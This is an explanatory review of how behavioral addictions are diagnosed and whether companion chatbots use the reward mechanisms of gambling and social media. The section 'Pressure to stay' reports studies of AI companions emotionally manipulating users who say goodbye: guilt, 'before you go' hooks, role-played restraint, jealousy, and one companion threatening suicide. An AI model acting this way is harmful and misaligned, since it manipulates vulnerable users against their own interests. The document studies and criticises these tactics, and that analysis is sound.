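# Behavioral addiction research and the evaluation of companion chatbots

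## What is a behavioral addiction, and how is one diagnosed?

A person with a behavioral addiction has lost control over an activity that involves no drug and continues it despite serious harm. According to *Salience and tolerance are not indicators of problematic social media use* (2025), the psychiatrist Isaac Marks introduced the term "non-chemical addictions" in 1990. Few behavioral addictions have since gained official recognition. In 2013 the American Psychiatric Association grouped gambling disorder with alcohol and drug disorders in DSM-5, the fifth edition of its diagnostic manual. The World Health Organization (WHO) then included gambling disorder and gaming disorder in ICD-11, the eleventh revision of its International Classification of Diseases, which member states approved in 2019. Researchers have proposed many others, including addictions to shopping, exercise, work, social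 media and, in the last few years, chatbots.

A companion chatbot is a chatbot that people use for sustained friendship, romance or emotional support. Some companies build products for this purpose. Replika, an early example, launched in 2017 and now runs on a large language model, the kind of program that also powers general assistants such as ChatGPT. Many people talk to general assistants for company too. In *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, Dagnino, Fante and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 studies of problematic AI use, mostly of these two kinds of system. They note that someone who starts using an assistant for practical tasks may gradually become emotionally involved without noticing. They also say that attachment comes easily because the chatbot is always available, does not judge and rarely disagrees. Whether such an attachment can amount to an addiction depends in part on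 which of several competing definitions of addiction one uses.

### The official criteria

DSM-5 defines gambling disorder as persistent and recurrent gambling that leads to clinically significant impairment or distress. Within a 12-month period the person must also show at least four of nine symptoms:

1. needing to bet larger sums to get the same excitement (tolerance);
2. restlessness or irritability when trying to cut down or stop (withdrawal);
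3. repeated failed efforts to control, reduce or stop gambling;
4. preoccupation with gambling;
5. gambling when distressed;
6. going back after a loss to win the money back ("chasing losses");
7. lying to hide the extent of the gambling;
8. endangering or losing a relationship, a job or an opportunity in education or work;
9. relying on other people for money when gambling has made the person's finances desperate.

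The diagnosis does not apply if a manic episode explains the gambling better.

For video games, DSM-5 contains only a proposed diagnosis, "internet gaming disorder." It appears in Section III, among conditions that need more research before the Association recognizes them. *Psychometric Assessment and Gender Invariance of the Polish Version of the Gaming Disorder Test* lists the nine proposed criteria. Seven are gambling criteria with gaming substituted for gambling. The proposal replaces the two gambling criteria about money, chasing losses and relying on others for funds, with loss of interest in other hobbies and continued heavy play despite known psychosocial problems. The threshold is five of the nine criteria within 12 months, again with significant impairment or distress.

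Because this kind of rule accepts any combination of enough symptoms, patients with the same diagnosis can have different symptoms. Two people with gambling disorder can have four symptoms each and none in common, and two people who meet the gaming threshold need share only one. *Overview of systematic reviews and meta-analyses on problematic video game use* (2026) reports this variation among patients as a major criticism of the gaming proposal, but notes that most DSM-5 diagnoses also allow it.

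ICD-11 instead defines gaming disorder by three features, all of which must be present: impaired control over gaming, increasing priority for gaming until it takes precedence over other interests and daily activities, and continuation or escalation despite negative consequences. The pattern must also result in "marked distress or significant impairment" in an important area of life, and it must normally last at least 12 months, though a clinician may shorten that period in severe cases. CISMeF's *Gaming disorder* reproduces the definition in full. WHO's *Frequently Asked Questions* page is slightly stricter, since it mentions impairment but not distress. It also says that the disorder seems to affect only a small proportion of players.

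The three features do not include tolerance or withdrawal. ICD-11 does list craving and longer or more frequent play, but as additional features that a diagnosis does not require, according to *Predictive power of the DSM-5 criteria for internet use disorder*. ICD-11 omits tolerance and withdrawal only for behavioral addictions. The blog post *What does it mean to be "addicted?"* explains that ICD-11 includes physiological adaptation, meaning tolerance, withdrawal or both, among the features of alcohol dependence but not of gambling disorder.

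The choice between the two manuals has a large effect on how many people receive a diagnosis. Jo and colleagues interviewed high-risk adolescents in Korea and found that 32.4% met the DSM-5 gaming criteria, while 6.4% met those of ICD-11, as reported in *Expert appraisal of criteria for assessing gaming disorder* (Castro-Calvo, King and colleagues, 2021). This gap doesn't show which manual is right, because there is no independent test for the disorder. Castro-Calvo and colleagues instead asked 29 specialists to judge every criterion in three anonymous rounds, with feedback on the group's answers between rounds. The specialists judged that ICD-11's guidelines, apart from the one about diminished interest in other activities, identify the disorder well. They doubted several of the DSM-5 criteria, including tolerance, and thought that playing to escape a bad mood could not separate problematic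 from unproblematic players. Their agreement is based on what they see in their clinics and in the literature, which is weaker evidence than a study that follows patients over time.

No official diagnosis covers social media or chatbots. WHO's 2024 manual, *Clinical descriptions and diagnostic requirements for ICD-11 mental, behavioural and neurodevelopmental disorders*, has separate entries for only two addictive behaviors, gambling and gaming. A clinician could in principle file a chatbot case under the residual category for "other specified" disorders due to addictive behaviors, but that category has no criteria written for chatbots. Vasiliu (2026), in *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots*, confirms that neither ICD-11 nor the current text revision of DSM-5 recognizes any disorder of chatbot use.

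### Six components

Many researchers who study an activity that the manuals do not cover take their criteria from the psychologist Mark Griffiths. His 2005 components model treats an activity as addictive if it shows the same six features as drug addiction. *Salience* means that the activity dominates a person's thinking, feelings and behavior. *Mood modification* is the lift, calm or numbness that the activity brings. *Tolerance* is the need for more of it to get the same effect, and *withdrawal* is the distress, irritability or restlessness when the person stops or cannot continue. *Conflict* covers quarrels with other people, damage to work or study, and the inner struggle of someone who wants to stop but does not. *Relapse* is the return to the old pattern after a period of abstinence or control.

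The model is easy to apply to new activities. Researchers can create a scale by replacing "gambling" with "using the chatbot" in six questionnaire items, and several scales for chatbot use were made in roughly this way. Critics call this the confirmatory approach, because researchers start by assuming that the new activity resembles drug use and then ask only about the resemblances. Vasiliu warns that this is a tautology, since a questionnaire built from the symptoms of addiction will produce results that look like addiction whatever its respondents are doing.

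Griffiths gives a partial answer in a 2017 commentary, *Behavioural addiction and substance addiction should be defined by their similarities not their dissimilarities*, which argues that a person must show all six components to count as addicted and that very few people do. Most of the questionnaires that other researchers derived from the model set a lower cut-off, so Griffiths concludes that the published prevalence rates for behavioral addictions are arguably inflated. A survey that counts users as "addicted" when they show only three or four components therefore does not have the support of the model's author.

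### A stricter definition and the reply to it

That commentary responded to *How can we conceptualize behavioural addiction without pathologizing common behaviours?* (Kardefelt-Winther and colleagues, 2017). Kardefelt-Winther and colleagues worried that, after DSM-5 classified gambling disorder as an addiction, researchers had begun to classify one common pastime after another the same way, and that the field would lose credibility if this continued. They define a behavioral addiction as a repeated behavior that causes significant harm or distress, severe enough to impair the person's functioning, and that the person continues without reducing over a significant period. The definition includes neither tolerance nor withdrawal.

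The definition has four exclusions. A behavior does not count as an addiction if an underlying condition, such as a depressive disorder, explains it better, or if the impairment results from a willful choice to do something potentially harmful, as in high-level sport. The definition also excludes a period of intensive involvement that takes time and attention from the rest of life without causing significant impairment or distress, and any behavior that results from a coping strategy.

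Griffiths accepts the exclusion for intensive but harmless involvement but rejects the other three because they would rule out a diagnosis for most people who are addicted to drugs. Many alcoholics drink to cope, and many have an underlying depression. The best-known model of how people become problem gamblers, which one of Kardefelt-Winther's co-authors helped to write, includes a group whose gambling develops from earlier disorders. Griffiths also argues that everyone with an addiction initially chose to do the thing they became addicted to.

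The point about choice is the weakest of these. An athlete who trains through injuries keeps choosing to train, and the exclusion is most naturally read as covering this kind of ongoing choice, so it proves little that drinkers also chose their first drink. The exclusion for underlying disorders also has a precedent in DSM-5, which does not count gambling that is better explained by a manic episode. But that exception is narrow, whereas depression and anxiety are common among people with every sort of addiction. Excluding cases on those grounds would deny a diagnosis to many patients who have lost control and are suffering for it.

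Griffiths's objection about coping is hard to answer, and it matters more for companion chatbots than for most activities because people go to them for comfort. If using something to cope rules out addiction to it, then hardly anyone could be addicted to a product whose purpose is emotional support, however badly things went. But Kardefelt-Winther and colleagues raise a real difficulty. Ballou and Van Rooij (2021), in *The relationship between mental well-being and dysregulated gaming*, found that of all the DSM-5 gaming criteria, playing to escape was the strongest single predictor of low well-being, and they caution that the question may pick out people who have problems to escape from. A coping motive therefore doesn't show whether the activity is causing the trouble or the reverse, so it seems more sensible to treat it as a reason to look for other causes than as grounds for dismissing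 the case.

The table shows where tolerance and withdrawal stand in each system.

| System | Tolerance | Withdrawal | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSM-5 gambling disorder | counts, not essential | counts, not essential | four of nine symptoms, with impairment or distress |
| DSM-5 internet gaming disorder (proposed) | counts, not essential | counts, not essential | five of nine symptoms, with impairment or distress |
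| ICD-11 gaming disorder | no role | no role | all three features, with distress or impairment |
| Six components (Griffiths) | essential | essential | all six |
| 2017 definition (Kardefelt-Winther and colleagues) | no role | no role | lasting, impairing harm or distress, and no exclusion applies |

### One heavy user under each system

Suppose that Ruth, a 41-year-old bookkeeper, talks to a companion chatbot for four hours most evenings. She thinks about these conversations while she is at work. She turns to the chatbot when she is anxious, and it calms her. Half an hour used to be enough, but now she needs more. When the service went down for a weekend, she was restless and short-tempered until it came back. She tells her sister that she spends her evenings reading. But she sleeps well, does her job well and sees her friends on Saturdays. She has never tried to cut down, because she sees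 no reason to, and the habit does not distress her.

No manual has criteria for chatbot addiction, so one has to apply existing criteria by analogy. Ruth has preoccupation, withdrawal, tolerance, escape and deception from the DSM-5 gaming list, and five symptoms meet the threshold. She has only four from the gambling list, because withdrawal there means irritability when trying to cut down and she has not tried, but four are enough for that list. A survey that only counted symptoms would classify her as disordered on both lists. A clinician would also look for the required impairment or distress, find neither, and make no diagnosis.

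She does not come close to meeting the ICD-11 criteria. It is debatable whether the chatbot has taken precedence over her other interests, but she has control over her use, and there are no negative consequences for her to ignore. She shows four of Griffiths's six components. The missing two are relapse, because she has nothing to relapse from, and conflict, unless the small lie to her sister counts. She is therefore not addicted under the strict rule, but she would be classed as addicted on a questionnaire with a cut-off of four. She does not meet the first requirement of the 2017 definition, because her use has caused no harm.

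Suppose that a year later Ruth is talking to the chatbot until three in the morning and has lost two clients. She has deleted the app three times and reinstalled it within days. Suppose also that she began using it after her husband died, and that her doctor has since diagnosed depression. By analogy she now satisfies both DSM-5 lists, all three ICD-11 features and all six components. She may still not qualify under the 2017 definition, because she uses the chatbot to cope and her depression may explain the behavior better. Everyone now agrees about the harm and the dispute is over whether its origin should matter, whereas the earlier disagreement came from counting symptoms without checking for harm.

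### Heavy use, problematic use, dependence and addiction

How much someone does something is a poor guide to whether they have a disorder. *Disordered gambling* gives the example of keen golfers, who spend a lot of time and money on the game, think about it when they are elsewhere and probably feel some discomfort after a week or two without it, but rarely seek treatment. In a survey by Ballou and Van Rooij, 424 Dutch and Flemish gamers played for 23 hours a week on average, and weekly playing time explained little or none of the variation in their well-being. Scores on questionnaires about disordered gaming were much more closely related to well-being. Across 972 versions of the analysis, a score one standard deviation higher typically went with well-being 0.39 standard deviations lower. The respondents volunteered through a gaming site and a public health campaign, and a single survey cannot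 establish causation. Eight of the nine scoring methods, which drew on DSM-5, ICD-11 and the definition that grew out of the 2017 proposal, among others, gave nearly the same correlation. The choice of definition seems to strongly affect who receives a diagnosis but to have little effect on the average relationship between scores and well-being.

*Concordance between gambling disorder, alcohol use disorder, and other behavioural addictions* (2026) cites a five-year study in which excessive involvement in several activities was often temporary, and notes that the field has little rigorous data that follow people over time. This is a reason to take the 12-month requirement seriously and to be careful with surveys that ask about the past week.

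Researchers are inconsistent in the terms they apply to chatbot use. Dagnino and colleagues found studies that treat "dependence" and "addiction" as synonyms, others that contrast them, and several that define neither. Vasiliu arranges the terms in a pyramid, with problematic use at the base, dependence above it and addiction at the top, each level including the one below. The pyramid is not quite consistent with Vasiliu's own description of dependence as a felt need for the chatbot that may come without clear impairment, because problematic use involves impairment or distress by definition. The first Ruth, for example, is dependent in this sense, but her use is not problematic.

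It is clearer to give each term a separate meaning. Problematic use is use linked to distress or impaired daily life, whatever the reason. Compulsive use is use that a person repeatedly fails to limit despite wanting to or being harmed by it. Emotional dependence is reliance on the chatbot for comfort or validation, with or without loss of control. Addiction requires both loss of control and serious harm. One person may fit one or several of these descriptions, and hours of use don't determine which ones apply. Vasiliu describes a 50-year-old man with a history of depression who created five "virtual lovers" in ChatGPT, all modeled on an idol. He spent about two hours a day with them, half as much time as Ruth spent during the year she had no problems, but his sleep and work suffered. With his psychiatrist's agreement, he replaced the five with two sisterly characters and dropped the romantic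 themes, and he gradually improved over the next ten days.

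## How do unpredictable rewards sustain gambling, and do companion chatbots use them?

Diagnostic criteria describe how a person with an addiction behaves, but they don't explain why some activities are harder to stop than others. For gambling, the oldest explanation still in use comes from animal experiments and concerns the timing of rewards. Writers on chatbots often borrow this explanation. This section covers what the experiments found, then whether chatbots reward their users in the same way.

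### Schedules of reward

In the 1930s the American psychologist B. F. Skinner began to study rats, and later pigeons, in boxes fitted with a lever or disc that could release food. A schedule of reinforcement is the rule that determines which presses bring food. On a continuous schedule, every press brings food. On a fixed-ratio schedule, food comes after a set number of presses, for example every tenth. A variable-ratio schedule may also give food once in ten presses on average, but the number of presses needed changes unpredictably from one reward to the next.

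Slot machines follow a random-ratio schedule, in which each play has the same chance of winning regardless of earlier results. This schedule is closely related to the variable-ratio schedule, but James, O'Malley and Tunney (2016) explain in *Why are Some Games More Addictive than Others* that a variable-ratio schedule usually has an upper limit on the wait for a reward. A random-ratio schedule has no such limit, and although most waits are short, a few are extremely long.

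Animals on a continuous schedule learn quickly and give up soon after the food stops. According to *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity*, animals on intermittent schedules, particularly variable-ratio schedules, respond at a higher rate and persist for much longer without reward. Psychologists have studied this persistence since the 1940s and call it the partial reinforcement extinction effect, where "extinction" means the fading of a behavior that is no longer rewarded. *Affective–associative two-process theory* offers one explanation, that animals respond to the number of expected rewards that fail to arrive. After ten presses without food, an animal that used to get food on every press has missed ten rewards, while an animal that used to get food on one press in ten has missed only one. Other theories hold that the animal has learned to keep going while frustrated, or that a run of failures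 eventually ends in food.

The arithmetic is similar for a gambler. Suppose a slot machine pays on one play in ten and the owner secretly switches off the payouts. A working machine produces 30 losses in a row with probability 0.9^30, or about 4%, but someone who keeps playing it will meet a first run of that length after about 226 plays on average, which takes less than half an hour at six seconds a play. Regular players have therefore seen many such runs end in a win. If a player initially thought there was a 1% chance that the payouts had stopped, 30 losses should raise that estimate only to about 19%. It would take 44 losses to make this the more likely explanation, whereas one loss would be enough if the machine had previously paid on every play.

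This example depends on rewards being rare as well as unpredictable, and experiments have not cleanly separated the two. James and colleagues cite an animal study that found no difference between fixed, variable and random schedules, and more recent work suggesting that random schedules produce more persistence than fixed ones, particularly when rewards are very rare. The evidence that intermittent rewards make behavior persist is therefore stronger than the evidence that unpredictability adds to this persistence.

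In their own experiment, 122 people played a simulated slot machine that paid on either 70% or 30% of plays. Once a player had won £10, the machine stopped paying, and the player could gamble or skip on each of 50 further rounds. As the theory predicts, players used to the lower rate kept gambling for longer. The researchers also varied the gap between plays. On the low-paying machine, players who had waited ten seconds between plays kept gambling for longer than those who had waited three. This result is compatible with the common view that fast games are the dangerous ones, because faster games let a person lose more bets in an hour, whereas this experiment counted how many of a fixed number of unrewarded plays people accepted.

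*Understanding the psychology of mobile gambling* reports that frequent gamblers take longer than others to stop once rewards end. James and colleagues suggest that long exposure to gambling might cause this, but people who are slow to give up may also be more likely to become frequent gamblers.

### Near misses and disguised losses

Slot machines can also make winning seem closer or more common than it is. A near miss is a loss that looks almost like a win, such as two cherries and a lemon where three cherries would have paid. Skinner suggested in 1953 that near misses encourage people to keep playing.

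The best-known experimental support comes from Clark, Lawrence and colleagues (2009), in *Gambling Near-Misses Enhance Motivation to Gamble and Recruit Win-Related Brain Circuitry*. In their experiment, 40 volunteers played a two-reel machine. On some rounds the player picked the symbol to match, and on others the computer did. A match won 50p, and a third of rounds were near misses, in which the reel stopped one position away from a match. When players had picked the symbol themselves, a near miss pleased them less than an ordinary loss but gave them a stronger desire to continue. The effect came mainly from near misses in which the symbol stopped just past the winning line. In brain scans of another 15 volunteers, near misses activated parts of the striatum and insula that also responded to wins. Clark and colleagues think that players mistake a near miss for a sign of growing skill, as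 it would be in target practice. Their result also separates wanting, the drive to seek an experience, from liking, the pleasure it gives. A UK trial later applied this distinction to chatbots.

A stronger desire to continue does not always lead to more play. Pisklak, Yong and Spetch (2019), in *The Near-Miss Effect in Slot Machines*, reviewed the experiments that measured actual play and found mixed results. In one that researchers often cite as proof, a near miss came before every win and signaled a 75% chance of winning on the next round, which does not happen on ordinary slot machines. Pisklak and colleagues then had students play for small sums. After 300 rounds, they replaced all the wins with near misses for some players and with less win-like losses for others. Among the 178 students who played on, the two groups did not differ significantly in how long they kept playing. A similar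 experiment with pigeons gave no clear result either.

These null results are not decisive, because the method may be poor at detecting such effects. In a further experiment, even a signal that pigeons had clearly learned to associate with food failed to prolong their pecking. There is good evidence that near misses can make people want to keep playing, but it is still unclear whether they make people play more.

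The case is stronger for losses disguised as wins. On a machine with many lines, a player may bet 80 cents, get 65 cents back and hear a victory jingle. *Measuring Gamblers’ Behaviour to Show That Negative Sounds Can Reveal the True* (Scarfe, Stange and Dixon, 2020) describes an experiment that measured how long players paused before the next spin, because they tend to pause longer after larger wins. Players paused equally long after a two-credit payout whether they had bet one credit and won a little or bet 20 credits and lost 18. They also overestimated how often they had won on the 20-credit game.

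Scarfe and colleagues then replaced the jingle after disguised losses with an unpleasant sound for 73 students, whose pauses became more like those after ordinary losses. The students' game had 27 real wins and 39 disguised losses in 200 spins, so anyone who mistook the disguised losses for wins would have seen a win rate of 33% instead of 13.5%. *Investigating Outcome Types and Betting Strategies in Roulette* describes a simulation of a commercial game in which betting on 20 lines instead of one raised the share of spins with some payout from 15.4% to 47.9%. Disguised losses may also affect how long people play. In an earlier experiment, high-risk gamblers continued longest when disguised losses were moderately common, perhaps because they broke up losing runs but weren't frequent enough for players to recognize them as losses.

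Video games also offer uncertain rewards. A loot box is a virtual package whose contents players discover only after opening it, and some games sell them for real money. *Addictive Motivational Scaffolds and the Structure of Social Media* calls paid loot boxes uncannily similar to gambling. As evidence that uncertain rewards can contribute to addiction, it cites experiments in which animals on variable reward schedules later made riskier choices than animals on fixed ones. These experiments are a reason to be wary of loot boxes, but they are weak evidence that people lose control of their spending.

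### Likes on social media

Social media is a closer comparison for chatbots because its rewards are social. Lindström, Bellander and colleagues (2021), in *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*, analyzed more than a million posts by 4,168 people on Instagram and on three forums about men's fashion, women's fashion and gardening. They treated each post as equivalent to a lever press in Skinner's experiments, and the likes it received as equivalent to the food.

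Their model assumes that people decide how long to wait before posting again by weighing the effort of posting in quick succession against the likes they miss by waiting. In a simple version, a wait of length τ counts as C/τ in effort and R̄τ in missed likes, where C is the person's sensitivity to effort and R̄ is the average rate of reward they expect. The total is smallest when τ = √(C/R̄), so people should post sooner when likes arrive faster. If R̄ quadruples, the best wait halves. After each post, the model raises R̄ if the reward was better than expected and lowers it if it was worse.

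For about 70% of the Instagram users, this model explained the timing of posts better than one in which people ignore likes and post at a steady average rate. Instagram users waited about 18% less, or roughly eight hours, when their expected rate of reward was high, and waits on the forums fell by 8% to 18%. To test for causation, the researchers had 176 people post memes during a 25-minute session and controlled the likes they received. Posts earned 0 to 9 likes in one half of the session and 10 to 19 in the other, and participants waited 10.9% longer between posts in the half with fewer likes.

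Lindström and colleagues conclude that their results support the popular picture of social media as a Skinner box. That is fair if it means that people respond to rewards, but the study does not show that unpredictable likes hold people as a slot machine does. The experiment changed the average number of likes, not their predictability, and the model's prediction would be the same if every post earned exactly the same number. The study also covers posting, not scrolling or checking, and likes barely affected one group of users. The researchers say that their data do not directly address whether heavy use is addictive.

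### Which chatbot features are variable rewards?

A chatbot's language model usually chooses each word partly at random, so the same message can get a different reply each time. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that lists this variation, along with notifications and agreeable replies, among the features that may encourage addictive use. But variation in wording is a variable reward only if some replies are clearly more rewarding than others. If a lonely person would find any of ten different replies comforting, the reward schedule is close to continuous, because nearly every message is rewarded.

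A button that discards a reply and generates another resembles a slot machine. Each press takes almost no effort, the result appears within seconds, and the user cannot predict whether the new reply will be better. If one reply in four pleases the user, the button rewards presses on a random-ratio schedule, with a 25% chance each time. Repeated pressing may also be innocent, since the user may just want one good reply before continuing the conversation.

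An app that charged users for a random picture, outfit or character would be a clearer case of unpredictable rewards. It would be selling loot boxes, so the concerns about loot boxes would apply directly. However, the company could remove the random draws without changing the chatbot's conversations.

Some companions also send unprompted messages. Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, interviewed 16 people who had begun romantic relationships with chatbots between the ages of 18 and 25. One woman was visiting her human boyfriend's city when her AI companion sent phone notifications asking where she was and why she was with someone else. Messages like these depend on elapsed time, not on how many times the user has acted, so they are not variable-ratio rewards. They might still encourage a user who has turned notifications off to check repeatedly. With notifications on,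 the user knows when a message is waiting, so the messages work more like reminders.

Daily streaks, which Vasiliu lists among the features that chatbots share with games, are predictable rather than variable rewards. A streak counts consecutive days of use, so the user knows exactly what the next visit will add. Users presumably keep returning because they don't want to lose the count.

In the clearest example of an intermittent reward from Chen and Hiniker's interviews, a woman's AI boyfriend would angrily block her during arguments, and she would have to work to win him back. This quickly used up her free daily messages, after which she had to pay for more. If his affection returned after an unpredictable number of messages, it was a variable-ratio reward, but her account does not establish that the number was unpredictable.

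Most conversations with chatbots seem to reward users much more often than gambling does. Vasiliu contrasts the unpredictable feedback of social media with the "guaranteed and immediate responses" of chatbots. Shen and colleagues reached a similar view after studying 334 Reddit entries about addictive chatbot use. They called the main attraction the "AI Genie" phenomenon, in which users can get exactly what they want with minimal effort. People who post about addiction on Reddit are not typical users, but a theory of chatbot addiction has to explain their behavior, and they describe something closer to continuous reward.

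Conditioning research predicts that a continuous reward schedule will create a habit quickly and that the habit will fade quickly once the rewards end. Heavy use of a chatbot that pleases its user every time could still be harmful. Slot machine players lose money on most plays and need a reason to continue, but users of such a chatbot have no losing run to persist through. They could spend every evening with it without the persistence that intermittent rewards produce.

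The disagreement is about what counts as the reward. A guaranteed reply isn't necessarily a good one, and Vasiliu's review also mentions "variable reinforcement" as a possible route to excessive use. How unpredictable the rewards are may depend on the user. Someone who wants company may be satisfied by almost any friendly message, while someone trying to perfect a role-play scene may find most replies disappointing and a few thrilling.

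### Looking for variable rewards in usage logs

A provider could investigate this with the session and message logs it already holds. It would first need a rating of each reply's quality that did not depend on what the user did next. Otherwise every retry would count as proof of a poor reply, and the argument would be circular.

The basic comparison is how often a user tries again after a poor reply and how often after a good one. Suppose Ruth, the bookkeeper from the earlier example, asks for a new version after 60% of poor replies and 5% of good ones. She is being selective, and a good reply usually ends her search. If she asks again after 60% of poor replies and 50% of good ones, a good reply hardly affects whether she stops, and her behavior looks more like a gambler's.

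A second comparison would test persistence. The variable-reward theory predicts that, among users who received equally good replies on average, those whose replies varied more in quality would keep trying for longer when quality fell, for instance after a bad software update. But people who make difficult requests may get more varied replies and also be more stubborn to begin with. Random assignment would remove this problem, but it would deliberately give some people a version that the theory predicts is harder to stop using, so it would need informed consent and a short time limit. The provider could also adapt the slot machine measure by comparing how long users pause after good and poor replies, allowing for reading time.

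Shen and colleagues worked from Reddit posts, which do not record each reply and retry. Chen and Hiniker saw mostly excerpts that their participants had chosen to share. Neither study could make these comparisons or show whether variable rewards keep people using chatbots.

### Pressure to stay

The evidence is better for a different way of prolonging use, which is emotional manipulation when a user says goodbye. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had a language model play the user in 1,200 short conversations, 200 on each of six companion apps, and end each one with a farewell. On five of the apps, 37.4% of the responses to the farewell were emotionally manipulative, ranging from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, a wellness product run by a public benefit corporation, produced none, so the overall figure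 is about 31%. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Others included claiming to be hurt, hinting at something the user would miss, and role-playing physical restraint.

The researchers then tested whether these tactics keep people chatting. After a 15-minute chat, 1,161 adults sent a farewell and received either a neutral goodbye or one of five manipulative replies. They were then free to leave. All five manipulative replies kept people longer than the neutral goodbye. The most effective was a hook, "before you go, I want to say one more thing." People who received it stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages on average, compared with 16 seconds and 0.23 messages after a neutral goodbye. In a follow-up experiment, the hook worked as well after a five-minute chat as after a 15-minute one.

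Curiosity explained the extra time after the hook, and anger explained some of the extra messages after all five replies, because people stayed to object. Enjoyment did not explain the extra time. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that had continued and found that 75.4% of the users had repeated that they were leaving. Many had answered out of politeness, and one offered to come back after eight in the evening.

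These effects are large in relative terms, but the longest average stay was under two minutes. The participants were paid, and the researchers told them when to say goodbye. The experiments show that a chatbot can delay an exit, but not whether repeated delays lead to compulsive use. In a final experiment, people who read the claims of hurt or the role-played restraint were more inclined to abandon the app than people who read a neutral goodbye, but people who read the hook were not. This suggests that companies have little commercial reason to drop the hook, which was the most effective tactic.

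Chen and Hiniker's interviews indicate how such pressure can feel in a months-long relationship. Participants described companions that ended nearly every message with a question, repeatedly asked whether the user really loved them, and became jealous of human partners. One woman had decided to delete her app after an exam, but the farewell conversation made her doubt it. Another tried to break up with her companion, and it threatened suicide.

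The researchers describe these behaviors as designs that "refuse to let go," but interviews with 16 people, some of whom had already posted about their relationships online, cannot establish how common the behaviors are or whether any company intended them. The companion that threatened suicide was a character created by another user and based on a mentally ill figure from a novel, so the threat may have come from the role-play rather than from an attempt by the company to retain customers. Either way, it frightened the woman who received it, and she said she was now scared to try another AI relationship.

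De Freitas and colleagues distinguish these tactics from reward loops, and conditioning research supports the distinction. A variable reward strengthens a habit over many repetitions, only some of which are rewarded. The farewell tactics worked on people who had met the chatbot minutes earlier, by making it awkward, unkind or annoying to leave. Someone who stays to reassure a pleading chatbot is mainly escaping an unpleasant feeling. The hook is a partial exception because it promises something of uncertain value. A single use exploits ordinary curiosity, but if a companion used the hook every night and only sometimes had something worth hearing, it would also become a variable reward.

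## Are tolerance and withdrawal reliable signs of compulsive use?

During the year when Ruth's chatbot use caused her no problems, she already needed much longer conversations than before and became irritable when the service went down. In a drug user, these changes would suggest that the body had adapted to the drug. When someone repeatedly takes a drug that raises dopamine, the brain compensates, for example by making its dopamine receptors less sensitive, and this produces tolerance. When the drug wears off, the compensation remains with nothing to oppose it, which produces withdrawal. In *Withdrawal and tolerance phenomenon in problem gambling*, Blaszczynski, Walker and Sharpe examined whether this account also fits gamblers, who take no drug.

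### Rising stakes in gambling

The DSM-5 criterion for tolerance in gambling combines a behavior, larger bets, with a motive, excitement. Blaszczynski and colleagues looked at the two separately in 63 people in treatment in Australia, of whom 19 had a gambling problem, 25 were dependent on alcohol and 19 had both problems. In the gambling group, 12 of the 16 who answered said they needed larger bets to get the excitement they wanted, as did 7 of 13 in the group with both problems. But when asked why they raised their bets, about 70% of each group said they hoped for bigger wins or a change of luck. Only 7 of the 38 gamblers mentioned excitement or keeping their "buzz." A yes-or-no question in the manual's wording therefore seems to count tolerance in many people who raise their bets for other reasons.

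Debt is one of these reasons. Suppose a man owes £500 and bets borrowed money on horses at ten to one. A winning bet of £50 would clear the debt. If the horse loses, he owes £550 and needs to bet £55. After ten losses in a row, he needs to bet about £130, even if each bet excites him as much as the first.

There is little direct evidence that gambling becomes less exciting with practice. In 1993 Mark Griffiths, who later proposed the six components, measured the heart rates of 30 adolescent boys who played slot machines. Their heart rates rose by about 22 beats a minute during play, whether they were regular players or not. Afterward, only the regular players' heart rates fell significantly, and Griffiths suggested that this might be an objective sign of tolerance. However, tolerance should make the rise during play smaller for regular players, and the rise was the same in both groups. Blaszczynski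 and colleagues think the other boys may have stayed excited because the machines were new to them. They had planned a more direct test in which 40 regular gamblers would record their bets and their excitement every ten minutes, but only three people responded.

### Rising hours in gaming

The proposed DSM-5 criterion for gaming defines tolerance as a need for more time rather than more money. King, Herd and Delfabbro (2017), in *Tolerance in Internet gaming disorder*, asked 630 adult gamers open questions and received 1,417 written answers. None of the gamers explicitly described a need for more time, including the 20 who met at least five of the nine DSM-5 criteria. Participants wanted to finish a level, see the rest of a story, keep up with friends or beat a harder opponent. Many also set higher standards as they improved, and one wanted to prove that he was in the top 5% of players. Playing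 time may therefore rise because the goals take longer to reach. One participant described spending eight to ten hours killing about 15 powerful enemies to get what his group wanted.

This finding is weaker evidence against tolerance than it may seem. One of the questions asked people why they had wanted to play for longer, and people naturally answer that with a reason. A drinker asked why he wants another drink may mention his nerves or his friends, but not that he needs more alcohol than he used to. The study also had few participants with likely gaming disorder and identified them only by their own answers to a checklist.

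King and colleagues leave open whether to drop tolerance or redefine it as getting less satisfaction from the same achievement as one's standards rise. *Generalised Versus Specific Internet Use-Related Addiction Problems* favors a broad definition, in which a gamer's "dose" includes progress, skill and status as well as time. It treats posting more and more about one's life as the equivalent on social networks. But a definition this broad makes it hard to tell tolerance from ambition. It would also cover a runner who no longer gets much satisfaction from ten-kilometer races and starts training for a marathon.

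Rising hours have some connection with disorder. *Altered reward processing in pathological computer gamers* cites a study in which students who met the criteria for gaming disorder also reported a steeper increase in their playing time. This doesn't show that they needed more play to get the same effect, and hours can rise for ordinary reasons. In *Diagnostic Criteria for Problematic Internet Use among U.S. University Students*, 55.6% of participants said they needed more and more time online to feel satisfied. In focus groups, participants attributed their growing use to easy access, including smartphones with unlimited data.

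### What happens when gamblers stop

About two thirds of the gamblers in the Australian study said they became restless or irritable when they tried to stop. The gamblers also completed a questionnaire about alcohol withdrawal, reworded for gambling, and their scores did not differ significantly from the alcohol group's. On a symptom checklist, 72% of the gambling group reported frequent irritability or agitation, compared with 46% of the alcohol group.

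The distress seems to be real, but groups of about 20 people are too small to show that it is as severe as alcohol withdrawal. The gambling group had last gambled an average of 67 days earlier, so many were relying on memory. Among the people with both problems, who could compare the two experiences directly, 32% reported frequent irritability after stopping gambling and 67% after stopping drinking, although their overall withdrawal scores for the two did not differ significantly.

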